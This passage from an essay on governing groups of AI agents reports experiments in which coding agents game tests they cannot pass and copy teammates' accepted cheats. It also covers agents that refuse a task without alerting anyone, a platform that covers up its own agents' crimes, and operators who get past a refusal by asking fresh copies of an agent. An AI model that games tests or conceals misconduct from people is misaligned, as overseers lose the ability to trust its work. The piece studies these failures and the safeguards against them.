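Cheating could also begin without an example. In teams whose shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents that saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

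A label of approval evidently matters, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. But a teammate's cheat also showed them how to get through a test that no correct program had passed. This would explain why catching the cheat didn't stop others from copying it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but it left the code where other agents could read it.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were planted to be always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Polanyi relied on overlapping neighbourhoods to spread good standards,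 but in these networks they spread cheating.

Several facts limit how far these results generalise. Every task was a programming problem that agents could not complete as specified, although that was also true of many tasks in the Hugging Face incident. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so copying is not inevitable. People also break rules more readily after seeing others do so, and the experiments included no people for comparison.

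Ending an agent's session removes a record of good conduct that the agent might want to protect, but it can also make repeated cheating less likely. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. The 70% figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes.

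### Dissent without anywhere to go

A physicist who cannot persuade a collaboration can leave it. Knorr Cetina compared large experiments to insect colonies, but noted that a physicist, unlike a honey-bee, can survive alone. Physicists can move to industry, teaching or a more solitary branch of physics, and may earn more there. They also have other jobs, such as university teaching, so they know people outside the experiment. Their objections therefore carry some weight. When members of OPERA kept their names off the neutrino paper, outsiders could see that people close to the experiment had doubts.

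An agent can refuse a task, but its operator can simply start another copy. Suppose that each copy has a 20% chance of agreeing to a questionable request. If the operator asks ten copies, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A refusal is a weak safeguard if nobody hears about it. In the Hugging Face incident, a few agents refused to take part, but none alerted a person. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, few agents in the group were likely to object, and their failure to alert anyone is weaker evidence about agents in general.

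Disapproval might still influence other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers a subordinate agent that objects to its coordinator's conduct, and says the effect on the coordinator is unknown. Vaid tested something similar among agents of equal rank. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the number that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they could see one cheater's code and nobody had posted a warning. A single warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the shared file instead of the chat had almost no effect.

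Agents may also keep appealing to an authority that ignores them. In another study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, three organisations owned the agents in the simulated town, and one of them ran the platform dishonestly, letting its own agents commit crimes and deleting the evidence. The agents filed 42 complaints, including 15 from the dishonest organisation's own agents, and the platform upheld none. The other two organisations' agents complained more on the second day than on the first. No agent proposed removing any of the dishonest organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. The runs lasted only two simulated days, so the agents had little time to learn, but people would probably have started looking for another platform.

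Designers can give an agent's refusal more force, as the navy did for the lowest-ranking sailors on a flight deck. If the checking agent's refusal blocked the saline order and sent an explanation to a named person at the hospital, nobody could get around it by starting another copy of the agent, and the hospital could not later deny that it had been warned.

### Speed and the authority in the background

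Scientists can correct one another slowly because most mistakes also spread slowly. Agents often leave less time for correction. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. One of the Hugging Face attackers allowed 40 seconds for objections, which was enough time for another agent to object but not for a person who was asleep.

Adding agents as reviewers would solve the shortage of time, but they might miss the same mistakes as the agents they review. People would then have to decide which cases to examine themselves, and some of the worst mistakes could be in cases where all the agents agreed.

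The people in the human examples were also subject to more authority than the phrase "without a manager" implies. Navigators and flight-deck crews served under a commanding officer, and the physicists at CERN depended on universities for their salaries and on funders for the next experiment. These cases show that people can divide work without detailed orders, but they are poor evidence that a group can be accountable when nobody outside it has power over its members.

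Agents inside one company also have such an authority, but OpenAI failed to use its authority in time. The comparison is weakest for agents that meet on the open internet. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. A harbourmaster could fine the ten. Bariach and Law argue that agents will soon face the same choice in places with no authority, fines or reputations, where even well-behaved agents may lose out to those that behave less well.

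### The case for institutions of agents

Agents are also easier to investigate than people, because investigators can record their work in far more detail and run it again. Vaid could show the same cheat to hundreds of agents and change only its label. Nobody could have returned the OPERA physicists to the day someone left the connector loose and had them repeat their work with no memory of the first attempt.

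This advantage shrinks when agents belong to different companies. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six kinds of evidence that an adequate record of a decision should contain. Software that follows fixed rules supplies five of them automatically. In Solozobov's analysis, systems of agents that delegate to one another supply none of them in full, partly because the evidence is scattered among vendors. The analysis is based on how such systems are built rather than on real logs, and the shared identities and signed messages described earlier could fill some of the gaps.

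Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think societies of agents can be governed through institutions, much as human societies are. They doubt that the usual way of training models, in which people reward good answers, can work for billions of agents, and compare it to a parent correcting a child. Human societies do not rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are defined, whoever fills them. The essay proposes similar roles for agents, with people still taking part. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI could check a risk assessment made by another branch of government.

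This is a good reply to much of the evidence above, because an institution can work even if its members don't fear punishment. In the simulated town, the strictest rules blocked forbidden actions before they took effect, and no crimes occurred in any run that used them. The design of the institution mattered too. The dishonest organisation upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against other organisations' agents when it ran the platform, but none of the 55 succeeded when the other organisations checked a shared record. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the technology they tested, but they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

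The courtroom comparison leaves out that it can matter who fills the roles. If the judge, the prosecutor and all the jurors are copies of one model, they may misread the same evidence in the same way. The comparison also leaves out that human judges and attorneys can lose their positions for misconduct. For similar accountability, a labour department's AI would need an official who answered for its audits.

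Automatic rules also only work on what software can recognise. The simulated town could block a punch, but not a permitted message that misled its reader. Software can more easily detect a missing unit, so the purchasing platform could have rejected the saline order whatever models the four agents ran on. But someone at the platform would first have had to write a rule against missing units and decide who could make exceptions to it.
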